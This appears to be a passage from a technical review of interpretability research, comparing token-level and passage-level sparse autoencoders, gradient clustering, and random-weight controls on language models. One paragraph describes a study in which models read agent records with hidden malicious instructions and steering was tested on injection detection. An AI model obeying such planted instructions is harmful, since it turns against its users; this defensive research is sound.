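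Three annotators read 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer and found 243 of them (87 per cent) meaningful. They used 174 different labels, 152 of which concerned meaning. One cluster held places in Germany. Two others separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, although the digits looked alike.

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with categories that people had defined in advance. A cluster matched a category if at least 90 per cent of its tokens belonged to it:

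| Kind of category | Clusters that matched |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 30% |
| Upper or lower case | 23% |
| Semantic tag, such as a person's name | 10% |
| Grammatical role in a formal grammar | 8.7% |
| Type of phrase | 6.3% |
| Dictionary grouping by meaning (WordNet) | 3.9% |
| First word of a sentence | 3.5% |
| Shared sequence of letters | 2.0% |
| Psychological word group (LIWC) | 1.5% |
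| Shared suffix | 0.5% |

With the parts of speech merged into nine broad classes, half of the clusters matched a class. Many of the rest were finer than any existing category or mixed two of them.

Each sample in this study is a single word in its context, yet most of the labels concern meaning. Much of that must be due to how Dalvi and colleagues filtered the tokens. They removed all or nearly all occurrences of commas, line breaks and "the", so these could not form clusters. No word could supply more than ten members, so an average cluster of 210 had to contain at least 21 different words. Michaud and colleagues kept the tokens their model predicted best, which favours punctuation and fixed phrases, while Dalvi and colleagues kept uncommon content words. Using single tokens as samples therefore does not guarantee surface clusters, and the result depends heavily on which tokens are included.

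Dalvi and colleagues also found that the clusters shifted with depth from shallow lexical patterns to semantic relations. In the embedding layer, where BERT has not yet used any context, many clusters consisted of words that share a sequence of letters. The number of such clusters fell steadily in later layers. Clusters based on suffixes were most common in the lower-middle layers, while those based on parts of speech, semantic tags and phrase types appeared mostly in the middle and upper layers.

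Some of their measurements don't fit that summary. The WordNet and LIWC groupings, which sort words by meaning, matched best in the embedding layer and less well after the middle layers. Clusters based on capital letters became more common with depth, and clusters of sentence-initial words appeared almost entirely in the last layers, though both are surface patterns. The influence of context seems to grow with depth, bringing in a word's grammatical role, the kind of thing it names, and some facts about layout.

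### How a sparse autoencoder learns from single positions

Clustering puts each vector in one group, whereas a sparse autoencoder can describe it with several features at once. This suits tokens that depend on more than one skill. The network takes the activation x_t at position t and computes a code f_t, which has one entry for each feature in its dictionary. It then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

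f_t = σ(W_enc x_t + b_enc)

x̂_t = W_dec f_t + b_dec

The function σ sets negative entries to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets to minimise

(1/T) Σ_t ( ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ‖f_t‖₁ )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the code's entries, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the largest entries, for example 20 per token on average.

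Each term of the sum involves one position only. If someone shuffled the activations of an entire library, the loss would be exactly the same. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this in the language of probability. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable codes under some prior belief about them. Because the penalties add up over positions, that prior is a product of separate factors:

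P(f_1, …, f_T) = P(f_1) × … × P(f_T)

The method thus assumes that the features active at one token carry no information about those active at the next. In real models, however, Lubana and colleagues found that combinations of the previous 500 activations could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. Any 500 vectors would account for some of this variance by chance, but the correlations between positions also changed over the course of a text.

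Independence between positions can't fully explain surface features, though. Under the same loss, a feature for "text about chemistry" could be active at every token of a chemistry text, and it would reduce the error at each one. The limit on active features probably matters more. When only 20 features can be active per token, training favours those that reduce the squared error most. If activations differ mainly by the current token and its grammar, most of the 20 will be features for tokens and grammar.

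### The charge against token-level features

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that the features of ordinary autoencoders are often noisy, local and specific to one token, such as a feature for "The" at the start of a sentence. They list dozens of features for the word "the" in one public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. That autoencoder has more than 32,000 features, so these examples don't show how common such features are.

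Bhalla and colleagues consider two explanations for the pattern. The models may have no deep representation of meaning for any method to find, or the methods may, by design, favour shallow patterns even where the activations contain richer ones. They think the second is more plausible. Linguists have long held that the meaning of a text changes slowly from word to word while syntax depends on local relations, and a method that treats tokens as independent cannot exploit this difference. This is a good reason to suspect the method, but it does not show that the models represent anything deeper. To test whether they do, the researchers built a different autoencoder.

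Their version reserves a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features. Those features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the remaining four fifths help with whatever error is left. An extra term in the loss then compares neighbouring tokens. Write z_t for the high-level part of the code at token t, and s for cosine similarity. For each token in a training batch, the term is

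−log [ exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σ_j exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}^(j)) ]

The denominator sums over the preceding-token codes of every text in the batch, including the token's own text. The term is small when a token's high-level features resemble those of the preceding token and differ from those of other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, the autoencoder could make the term small by keeping the same features active everywhere. A second term is the same except that the two tokens swap roles.

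To test the result, Bhalla and colleagues trained linear probes on the codes for the last 20 tokens of exam questions. They used three labels for each token:

- the subject of the question, such as European history, as a stand-in for meaning
- the particular question it came from, as a stand-in for context
- its part of speech, as a stand-in for syntax

Some probes could use only 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, and others could use all of them. On both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, probes using the new codes were clearly more accurate than those using ordinary ones for subject and question, with little or no loss for part of speech. The new autoencoders also reconstructed the activations almost as well, explaining 94 per cent of the variance on Pythia-160M, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary autoencoders.

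Bhalla and colleagues also probed the raw activations and plotted them in two dimensions, where the activations grouped partly by subject, partly by question and partly by part of speech. The probes on the codes are enough to show that the activations contain information about the subject of a text. A code is a fixed function of a single activation, so any information about the subject that a probe finds in the code must already have been in the activation. The first reading is therefore false if it means that the activations contain no such information.

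The nearly equal reconstruction errors are awkward for anyone who wants to treat a dictionary's features as the model's own units. Two dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well, one mostly in terms of syntax and the other with much more about subject matter. The activations do not determine which is right. The training term makes the choice, and small changes to it have large effects, as these results for Pythia-160M with five features per probe show:

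| Change to the method | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the comparison term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbours | −7 points | −10 points | +1 point |
| Compare with a random earlier token, up to about 25 back | −2 points | +11 points | −10 points |
| Give half of the dictionary to high-level features | +2 points | +9 points | −8 points |

Comparing more distant tokens made it easier to tell which question a token came from and harder to tell its part of speech, but hardly changed how easy it was to tell the subject. Telling questions apart may not depend on meaning, since a trace of one unusual word might be enough.

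The separation into high-level and low-level features may be less reliable than it looks. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder, measured how long each feature's signal lasted after activation, and found no clear separation between the two groups. On Pythia-160M, the group expected to change slowly changed more abruptly from token to token than the other, the reverse of what Bhalla and colleagues had reported.

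### Averaging over a passage

A more drastic remedy is to make each training sample a passage instead of a token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an ordinary autoencoder on the averages. They describe averaging as a low-pass filter, which keeps what varies slowly along the text and removes what varies quickly.

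Suppose a passage has 128 tokens and contains one closing bracket, which adds a component of size 10 to the activation at that token. The passage's topic adds a component of size 1 at every token. At the bracket, the bracket component is ten times larger than the topic component. Averaging over the passage shrinks the bracket component to 10/128, or about 0.08, but leaves the topic component at 1. An autoencoder that minimises squared error on these averages will therefore use its features to represent the topic.

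Der and colleagues give an example from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, in which a reply wrongly states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder, summed over the reply, concerned digits and numerical reasoning. The strongest features of the turn-averaged autoencoder included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues chose this example because it showed the contrast well, but they also had Claude compare both kinds of feature list with summaries of 2,000 replies. Claude judged the turn-averaged list more complete in about 80 per cent of comparisons with the token-level list that used each feature's maximum over the reply.

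Wang, Yang and colleagues made the closest comparison so far in *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026), a separate paper from the loss-curve study under the same two surnames. They trained all their autoencoders on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the same billion tokens of the Pile, 65,536 features and a limit of 128 active features per sample. An ordinary autoencoder and a version of the design by Bhalla and colleagues took single-token activations as input. A third, Mean-Chunk, reconstructed the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. A fourth, Cross-Chunk, took one passage's average activation and was trained to predict that of a neighbouring passage, which the model had processed separately.

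Changing the sample from a token to a passage doubled the share of high-level features, from 17.2 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder to 34.8 per cent for Mean-Chunk. Adding the neighbouring-token term, which encourages features to persist, made no difference by this measure (16.8 per cent), although the term applies to only a fifth of the dictionary. These figures come from 1,000 randomly chosen features per dictionary, so sampling error is only about three percentage points.

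The comparison keeps the text and the dictionary fixed, but other things differ. Mean-Chunk uses 128 active features for a whole 200-token passage, whereas a token-level autoencoder can use 128 at each of the 200 positions. Mean-Chunk was also trained on only about 5 million averages, while the token-level autoencoder was trained on a billion separate activations. These differences are hard to avoid when the samples change from tokens to passages, but either could affect the features.

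### How a judge decided what was high-level

The judge was another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each feature it received ten texts that activated the feature strongly, all from different documents, without the name of the method or the activation values. It then assigned one of three levels:

- Level 0: no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten texts.
- Level 1: a surface rule alone explains at least eight.
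- Level 2: one coherent concept or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature counted as high-level if it reached level 2 and no surface rule was enough to explain it. The judge also had instructions not to accept a consistent topic alone.

The rubric counts local syntax and named entities as surface rules, along with exact words, punctuation and markup. Dalvi and colleagues classed a cluster of places in Germany as semantic in BERT, but it might well not count as high-level under this rubric. Most of Gordon and colleagues' grammar clusters would also fail. The 17.2 per cent is therefore a strict figure, and the other 82.8 per cent are not all surface patterns, because features with no recognisable rule fail too. By the same standard, nearly two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features are not high-level.

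Withholding the activation values could have put the token-level features at a disadvantage. If a feature responds to a particular use of one word, a judge who is not told which word activated it may miss the pattern in a long text. This problem does not arise for a feature that describes the whole passage. Judging each feature twice, once with the most active tokens marked and once without, would show how much of the gap this explains.

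### Backtracking without the word "wait"

A second test by Wang and colleagues concerns reasoning. A feature for backtracking should respond to "The route is blocked; let's return and try another," which expresses backtracking without any of the usual words for it, but not to "Please wait by the entrance," where "wait" has nothing to do with backtracking.

The researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning and induction. Using 400 passages of each kind, they picked one feature per kind for each autoencoder, and set a threshold that gave false alarms on at most 5 per cent of ordinary documents. For each of the remaining 100 passages of each kind, the same model wrote one new passage that kept the reasoning without the cue words and another that kept the cue words without the reasoning.

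Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66 per cent of backtracking passages that contained no cue words. The features of both token-level autoencoders detected under 5 per cent, about as many as they would flag in unrelated text. Mean-Chunk's feature must therefore respond to something in the averaged activations beyond the usual vocabulary of backtracking.

However, the gap overstates the difference between the methods. The writer of the rewritten passages had instructions to remove the usual cue words and the words observed to activate the token-level features. There was no equivalent search for words that Mean-Chunk's feature relied on. On the original passages, where cue words could occur, the token-level design with the neighbouring-token term had the highest average recall across the five kinds of reasoning. The test also used only one feature per kind of reasoning, so a combination of several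 token-level features might have done much better.

Wang and colleagues score each autoencoder on the two rewritten sets by averaging the share it detects without cue words and the share it correctly rejects when only the cue words remain. Over all five kinds, the ordinary autoencoder scored 46.6 per cent and the one with the neighbouring-token term scored 25.9. Versions trained both to reconstruct a passage and to predict its neighbour scored from 59.2 to 64.0. A detector that never responds to anything would score 50, since it would miss every real case and reject every false one, so the passage-level features beat it by only 9 to 14 points.

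### What averaging leaves out

Averaging has a bias too, because it favours whatever changes slowly, whether or not that is important to the model. Der and colleagues tested this by asking Claude to pick out the right text from ten candidates, given only a list of feature descriptions. Claude succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with the strongest token-level features and 73.9 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features. The averaged features describe a text more completely but lose the details that distinguish it from others.

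Averaging over a passage also loses some human-named tasks. The model finds the indirect object at one position, where it has to produce "Mary", so averaging over a long passage would shrink the activity behind that prediction, as it does for the brackets. A passage-level method could find a feature for stories about gifts but miss the mechanism that works out who received the gift. Averaging easily finds topic, tone and language because they persist over a passage, but they are properties of the text more than things the model does.

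Some surface patterns also survive averaging. Computer code has brackets throughout, so a component for brackets will be large in its average. More generally, the average over a passage reflects how often each word occurs, and word counts are often enough to identify a topic. Even an untrained network's averages could contain this information, so it is important to compare against one. The backtracking test partly avoids this problem by changing the vocabulary.

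Another measurement by Wang and colleagues suggests that the token-level codes had not lost the topic in the first place. They encoded 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields, averaging the token-level codes over each document, and checked how many of a paper's ten neighbours belonged to the same field:

| Autoencoder | High-level features | Backtracking found without cue words | Neighbours in the same field |
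|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single tokens | 17.2% | under 5% | 66.7% |
| Single tokens with the neighbouring-token term | 16.8% | under 5% | 67.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | 34.8% | 66% | 66.6% |

Mean-Chunk had twice the ordinary autoencoder's share of high-level features but grouped papers by field no better. Cross-Chunk did best, at 70.6 per cent. The token-level codes apparently already contained information about a paper's field, spread over many features whose individual labels would not mention it. This is the best evidence that reading token-level features one at a time understates what a model represents, because most of them appear to be about words and punctuation.

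The argument extends cautiously to token-level clustering. Gradient and susceptibility clustering also treat each token separately and sort samples by their largest differences. But they use measures of how predictions depend on weights, so a result about activations doesn't automatically apply to them. The corresponding test would be to sum gradients over whole documents before clustering.

### Information the model holds and information it uses

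A text's subject may be readable from an activation even if the model does not use it to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues removed the character count from a model's activations, which settled whether the model used it to predict line breaks.

Luo and colleagues come closer to such a test for slowly changing information. Their autoencoder gives every feature a memory. If a_t is the feature's activation at token t, the reconstruction uses a running average

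h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

and training chooses a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. A feature with λ near 0 depends almost entirely on the current token, while one with λ near 1 changes over many tokens. Nobody decides in advance which features should be slow. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, most features turned out fast, with a small tail of slow ones, and the pattern held for different starting points and lengths of text.

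The autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation at each separate token, so it favours whatever distinguishes one token from the next. The apparent predominance of local features may partly reflect this preference rather than what the model represents. The fast features often responded to letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns. The slow features identified the subject of an exam question nearly as well as features chosen using the subject labels. But they were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, so someone who labelled them by the tokens where they are active might easily mistake them for surface features.

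Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features affect what a model does, using records of AI agents that had read emails or web pages, some with hidden malicious instructions. Gemma 2 2B read each record and then answered whether it contained such an instruction. Just before the answer, the researchers shifted the model's activation by a tenth of its length, along or against a direction built from a few features. Directions from slow features moved the answer the most and most consistently, at every distance up to 350 tokens from the hidden text. Directions from ordinary autoencoders had little effect or moved the answer the wrong way.

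So the model does respond to at least some of this slowly changing information, though here a question had asked for it directly. Adding a direction also shows only that the model can respond to a signal, not that it was relying on that signal before. Wang and colleagues' steering experiments have the same limitation. They added each feature's direction to the activations and checked whether the generated text moved towards the feature's description, which worked best with Mean-Chunk. Removing a feature, such as the one for backtracking, and measuring which next-token predictions get worse would be a stronger test of whether it belongs to one of the model's skills.

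## Clustering the gradients of whole documents

Gradient Atoms, a method from March 2026, computes one gradient for each training document, whereas Michaud and colleagues computed one for each token. It then breaks the gradients into shared components, called atoms. The most coherent atoms, with descriptions such as simple arithmetic and grammar editing, look far more like tasks than the token clusters do.

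A document's loss is normally the average loss over its T tokens, so its gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients:

g_doc = (g₁ + … + g_T) / T

As with activations, averaging can reveal a weak component shared by all the tokens. Suppose each token's gradient combines a task component of length 1, which is the same throughout the document, with a component of length 10 specific to that token. If the token-specific components point in unrelated directions, the gradients of two single tokens from different documents on the same task have a cosine of about 0.01, while the average gradients of two 100-token documents on that task have a cosine of about 0.5.

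In real text, the token components are related. For example, the repeated markers and line breaks in a bulleted list reinforce each other in the average gradient, as brackets do in the average activation of computer code.

### From 5,000 documents to 500 components

The experiment used 5,000 pairs of instructions and answers and Gemma-3 4B IT, an open chat model from Google with about 4 billion weights. It went as follows:

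1. Fine-tune the model on the pairs with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices. Here they modify the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which help determine where an attention head attends and what information it brings back. The 136 added matrices have 2.2 million weights in total.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each document with respect to those weights. This took 170 seconds on eight A100 chips.
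3. Rotate and rescale the gradients with EKFAC, an approximation to the curvature of the loss, so that a few sharply curved directions do not dominate.
4. Use sparse dictionary learning to find 500 atoms that can rebuild the gradients, with only a few atoms per document.
5. Rank the atoms by coherence, a score for how closely the gradients of an atom's most active documents agree.
6. Read the 20 documents that activate an atom most strongly, and describe what they share.

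In its standard form, dictionary learning looks for atoms d_k and coefficients c_ik that minimise

½ Σ_i ‖g_i − Σ_k c_ik d_k‖² + α Σ_i Σ_k |c_ik|

The first term is the error in reconstructing each document's gradient g_i. The second keeps most coefficients at zero, like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder. α was 0.1. The steps after fine-tuning take about 25 minutes and use no task labels.

### What the components contain

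These are some of the 50 most coherent atoms:

| Rank | Coherence | Active documents | What the documents share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 139 | trivia questions with one-word or numeric answers |
| 2 | 0.672 | 110 | grammar and sentence editing |
| 3 | 0.647 | 156 | yes/no or true/false classification |
| 4 | 0.643 | 124 | simple arithmetic |
| 5 | 0.614 | 176 | sorting items into several categories |
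| 14 | 0.230 | 57 | the answer asks for input that the user left out |
| 23 | 0.154 | 45 | essays and other long texts |
| 38 | 0.111 | 47 | systematic refusal when the input is unclear |
| 41 | 0.103 | 143 | bulleted lists |
| 42 | 0.103 | 46 | numbered lists |
| 50 | 0.084 | 129 | general knowledge questions |

Only five of the 500 atoms score above 0.5, 16 score above 0.2 and 43 above 0.1. The scores fall gradually after the first few, so the number of "coherent" atoms depends on the chosen threshold. The 450 atoms below rank 50 score no higher than 0.084. The list of tasks therefore describes at most a tenth of the atoms, chosen for their coherence, whereas Gordon and colleagues labelled all 510 of their token clusters.

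Formats still appear in that tenth. Judging by the descriptions, six of the 50 concern only the length or layout of the answer, including bulleted lists, numbered lists and "concise direct answers" to mixed tasks. About ten more combine a task with a form, such as trivia with one-word answers. The remaining two thirds or so concern a kind of task or text, such as summarising, writing code or drafting letters.

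As with the token clusters, a task that people call by one name is often split across several atoms. Simple arithmetic, multi-step arithmetic, mathematical word problems and numeric computation each have an atom, and three atoms involve correcting grammar. Translation shares an atom with changes of voice and tense. Both refusal atoms concern missing or unclear input rather than harmful requests.

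Four of the five most coherent atoms involve answers of a word or two, or a number. The atom for short trivia scores 0.725, while the atom for essays scores 0.154. Long answers should have had an advantage if tasks emerged mainly because of averaging over many tokens. Essays also vary more, which could explain some of the gap, but the pattern is a reason to suspect that answer format still matters a great deal.

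### Adding a component to the weights

The steering test adds an atom to the model's weights or subtracts it, then measures how often a behaviour occurs. One change raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent. Another reduced systematic refusal from 50 per cent to zero.

These effects are causal, because changing the weights changed the behaviour. They also provide further evidence for the description of the list atom, which a reader had inferred from only 20 documents. Both behaviours match atoms with coherence scores of only about 0.1, so a low score doesn't mean that an atom is useless. The fall in refusal is weaker evidence than the rise in lists, since many kinds of disruption can stop a model from refusing.

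The test provides more limited evidence about the model's organisation. A small change δ in the weights changes the loss on document i by roughly g_i · δ, so if an atom is a gradient that many documents share, moving the weights against it lowers the loss on all of them. Steering with the list atom therefore resembles a little extra training on documents with bulleted lists, which should produce more lists whether the model has one mechanism for them or several. As with steering by activations, only removing a component could show that the model normally depends on it.

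Steering also does not identify which training documents caused a behaviour. Rosser and Lee tested this in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* by removing documents and retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, another open model, on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, refusal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods, including EKFAC, to pick out the documents that seemed most responsible for each behaviour. Except for refusal, removing the top 10 or 25 per cent generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. Even deleting all the bold markup from the training answers did not reduce the share of the model's answers that used it.

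Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of these behaviours and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Training it on coding problems alone also produced most of them, though not refusal. The same could be true of bulleted lists in Gemma, in which case an atom could control lists effectively even though its documents never taught the model to write them.

### Tasks or answer formats

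An instruction to classify a sentence usually gets a one-word answer, and an arithmetic question usually gets a number, so the descriptions of the atoms can't separate task from format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two by rewriting the questions in each of five benchmarks into seven answer formats. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and computer code. Two formats asked for a binary judgment, four for a choice among labelled options, and one for JSON, a structured data format. The researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting sets.

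The cosines came out as follows, after a correction for how noisy the gradients were within each set:

| What two sets of examples share | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Kind of answer format, but not task | about 0.4 |
| Task, but not kind of answer format | about 0.0 |

The ordering held for models with 1 to 13 billion weights from four families, and at checkpoints throughout pretraining, including ten from Pythia. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the atoms are tasks in the ordinary sense. For example, the atom for yes/no classification may represent answering yes or no rather than the task of classifying.

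Kim, Jung and colleagues left out the embedding and unembedding weights to prevent shared vocabulary from causing the similarity between gradients. But the gradients of the other weights still depend on the next token through the error signal, as they do when single tokens are clustered. When the loss covers only an answer such as "B", the gradient of the whole example is a gradient on one or two tokens, so clustering whole documents differs very little from clustering single tokens. Token identity can't be the whole explanation, though, because examples with the options A to D also aligned with examples whose options were 1 to 4.

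A different comparison shows that gradients still contain information about the task. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote the answers to 12 tasks in four formats and accumulated gradients over sets of examples with the same instruction. For each set, they subtracted the average gradient direction over the four formats, which left only the part that changed with format. That part matched the set's own task better than the other 11 in all 48 uncorrupted cases, and this held in three models.

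Tasks affect gradients, but the effect depends on the format. The two findings are compatible because Gan and colleagues compared matching formats, while the near-zero cosine came from comparing different ones. Their measure also barely changed when they shuffled the correct answers among the questions. It could identify a task from its instruction and typical answers without detecting whether the answers were right, so it captures skill only in a limited sense.

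### Everything else that changed

Gradient Atoms differs from the token clustering of Michaud and colleagues in much more than the size of the sample:

| | Token clusters | Gradient Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | one well-predicted token | one document |
| Text | the Pile | instructions with answers |
| Stage of training | pretraining | fine-tuning of a chat model |
| Size of the model | 70 million weights | 4 billion weights |
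| Weights in the gradient | 19 million, in attention and MLP layers | 2.2 million, added to attention layers |
| Adjustment of the gradients | scaled to equal length | corrected for curvature |
| Grouping | one cluster per sample | several components per sample |

The difference in text is probably the most serious confound. Instruction data is already divided into tasks, and many instructions name the task, as in "Correct the grammar" or "Summarise this article". Ordinary text, such as a page from the Pile, has no such division for an algorithm to recover and rarely names a task. Rai and colleagues show how readily clustering recovers tasks that were prepared in advance. They pooled prompts from four tasks, including arithmetic and finding the indirect object, and clustered them without labels. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, and some clusters even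 separated sentences with two people from sentences with three.

Whole documents from the web give a different result. *Organize the Web* (2025) clusters web pages by their embeddings, which are vectors that another model computes to represent the pages' content. The 24 clusters matched the pages' topics much more closely than their formats, with scores of about 0.46 and 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no relationship. Using 576 clusters made little difference. Embeddings are not gradients, so the gradients of web pages might cluster differently, but these results show that larger samples of text do not automatically group by task.

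Fine-tuning data can also divide by style when the task stays the same. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, had two models write solutions to mathematics problems, then clustered the gradient of each whole solution. The clusters matched the model that wrote each solution with an F1 score of 98.7 per cent. The two models may reason differently, but they also differ in wording and layout, and a reader shown only the clusters might take either cluster for a skill.

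Samples of more than one token can also differ in length. *DeGMatch* (2026) compares 4,000 short instruction examples with 4,000 long reasoning texts. The average direction of the gradients accounted for only 1.6 per cent of their squared size in the instruction examples and for much more in the long texts. This is consistent with an effect of length but doesn't prove one. Still, clustering documents of very different lengths might partly sort them by length.

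Allowing several components per sample seems less important. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) assigned each example to exactly one cluster and still found broad groups. It clustered whole-example gradients from a mixture of finance, children's stories, code and mathematics, and found seven clusters. One had typical words such as "stock", "tax" and "loan", and another had "mom", "happy" and "Lily". Others cut across the sources, such as a cluster with both "function" and "price". Lists of typical words can't show whether these clusters are skills, and the mixture was again already divided by source. But the method did not split the examples by commas and brackets, and nothing forced it to.

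A simpler technique comes close to the missing link between tokens and documents. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning*, represented each token by

g_t = (p_t − 1) h_t

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the correct token and h_t is the last layer's activation. They averaged these vectors over each example and used k-means to assign it to one cluster. They describe the examples in each cluster as having similar instructional aims and patterns of reasoning. The step from token to document is explicit here, but there is no matching clustering of the separate token vectors. The formula also drops most of the error signal, so the correct token affects the vector only through its probability. A token-level version might therefore have fewer single-token clusters to begin with.

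### An experiment that changes only the sample

A document's gradient is an average of its token gradients, so a researcher could compute the token gradients once and reuse them to cluster single tokens, passages of 8, 64 and 512 tokens, and whole documents. The model, weights and text would stay the same. At each size, the same algorithm would group an equal number of samples into the same number of clusters. People who did not know the sample size would then label every cluster, not only the most coherent ones.

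Running this on both the Pile and instruction data would separate the effect of sample size from that of the type of text. If tasks appeared among the Pile's clusters as the passages grew longer, sample size would explain them. If they appeared only in the instruction data, even for single tokens, the prepared tasks in that data would be the better explanation. Both could matter, in which case tasks might appear only for long samples of instruction data.

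Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Averaging the gradients of tokens drawn at random from many documents would show the effect of averaging alone, since such samples have no common task. Writing the instruction data in crossed formats, as Kim, Jung and colleagues did, would prevent a cluster of one-word answers from being mistaken for a cluster of classification problems. The low-loss filter must also either apply to the same tokens at every sample size or be absent throughout. Otherwise the long samples would include unpredictable words that the filter had removed from the single-token samples, and the comparison would again change both the sample size and the kind of tokens included.

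## Controls with untrained networks, word-pair statistics and larger models

A surface cluster can come from the model, the text or the method, and clustering one trained model can't show which. Other experiments change one of the three at a time. Researchers have applied the same method to networks with random weights, replaced the network with counts of short token sequences, removed word-pair prediction from trained models, and repeated measurements on larger models. Most of this work concerns autoencoder features or predictions, so applying it to skill clusters requires further argument.

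### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on altered versions of the same models. An earlier title of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, states the result more bluntly. They compared five versions:

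| Version | What remains of the training |
|---|---|
| Trained model | everything |
| All weights replaced by random numbers | the mean and spread of each weight matrix |
| The same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding | also the vectors for individual tokens |
| Pythia before its first training step | nothing |
| Trained model with random input vectors | all the later weights, but a token gets a new vector at each occurrence |

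The last version is a negative control, because no feature can respond consistently to "river" if the word enters the network as a different random vector each time.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B passages that activated each feature and had it generate a description of the feature. They then had it use the description to predict whether marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and randomised versions scored about the same, while the version with random inputs scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

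So a good average score for readable features doesn't show that training produced them. The features of the trained and randomised versions did differ, however. Heap and colleagues printed nine examples from the randomised versions, and in the passages shown, each responds to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers", "small" or "tasks". One responds to "Stark" in the name of a Mississippi town, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the fictional Tony Stark. These uses share only their spelling, but the automatic description refers to people or entities with authority over something. An automatic label can evidently make a surface pattern sound like a concept.

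The trained model has features of this kind too, including one for "Security". Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, but in randomised ones it was usually lower and did not increase. Only trained models had features that covered many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. Training therefore makes a difference that the average scores don't capture. A wide spread isn't proof of abstraction, though, because a feature for "any digit" would cover many tokens and still be a surface pattern.

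Random networks can yield readable features because every token starts with its own vector. Multiplying these vectors by a random matrix usually keeps them distinct, and the same token still produces similar activations. An autoencoder can then recover the tokens even though the network has learned nothing about them.

Replies in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly accept the measurements but dispute their importance. One contributor argues that single-token features are the easiest kind to describe automatically, since "activates on this token" is simple to check. Another blames the way researchers evaluate autoencoders, and would bet that features from random networks are much worse in quality. The discussion also quotes a 2023 test by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights, which yielded many single-token features and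 others that the researchers could not sensibly interpret. The contributors defend sparse autoencoders fairly, but they also accept that single-token features appear in an untrained model, which is the point that matters for surface patterns.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. In the paper's equivalent for language models, a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted, to some extent, whether a film review was positive or negative. The paper therefore recommends comparing results with those from a randomised copy of the network, because an effect can be well above chance and still no larger than a random network would give.

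In a related check without a language model, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well without learning the features that produced it.

### What random weights would do to gradient clusters

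An untrained Pythia model gives all 50,304 possible tokens roughly the same probability, so its loss is about 10.8 on every token and it has no skill at closing brackets. If clustering its internal activity still produces a group of closing brackets, the group must come from the text and the method. Finding the same group in the trained model is therefore not evidence of learning.

Clustering by gradients should be especially prone to this, because the error signal at the logits, p − e_y, depends on the next token. Suppose every one of V possible tokens has probability 1/V. Two samples with the same next token then have identical error signals, with a cosine of 1. For two samples with different next tokens, the cosine is

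−1 / (V − 1)

which is practically zero when V is 50,304. In a trained model, two confident predictions of the same token could have a cosine as low as 0.5 at this point. An untrained network therefore separates samples by next token more cleanly than a trained one. Its random unembedding matrix largely preserves the separation, since random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly at right angles to each other.

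The inputs to each layer of an untrained network would still vary with the context, so the network could produce a cluster that a reader would label "newline after closing brace".

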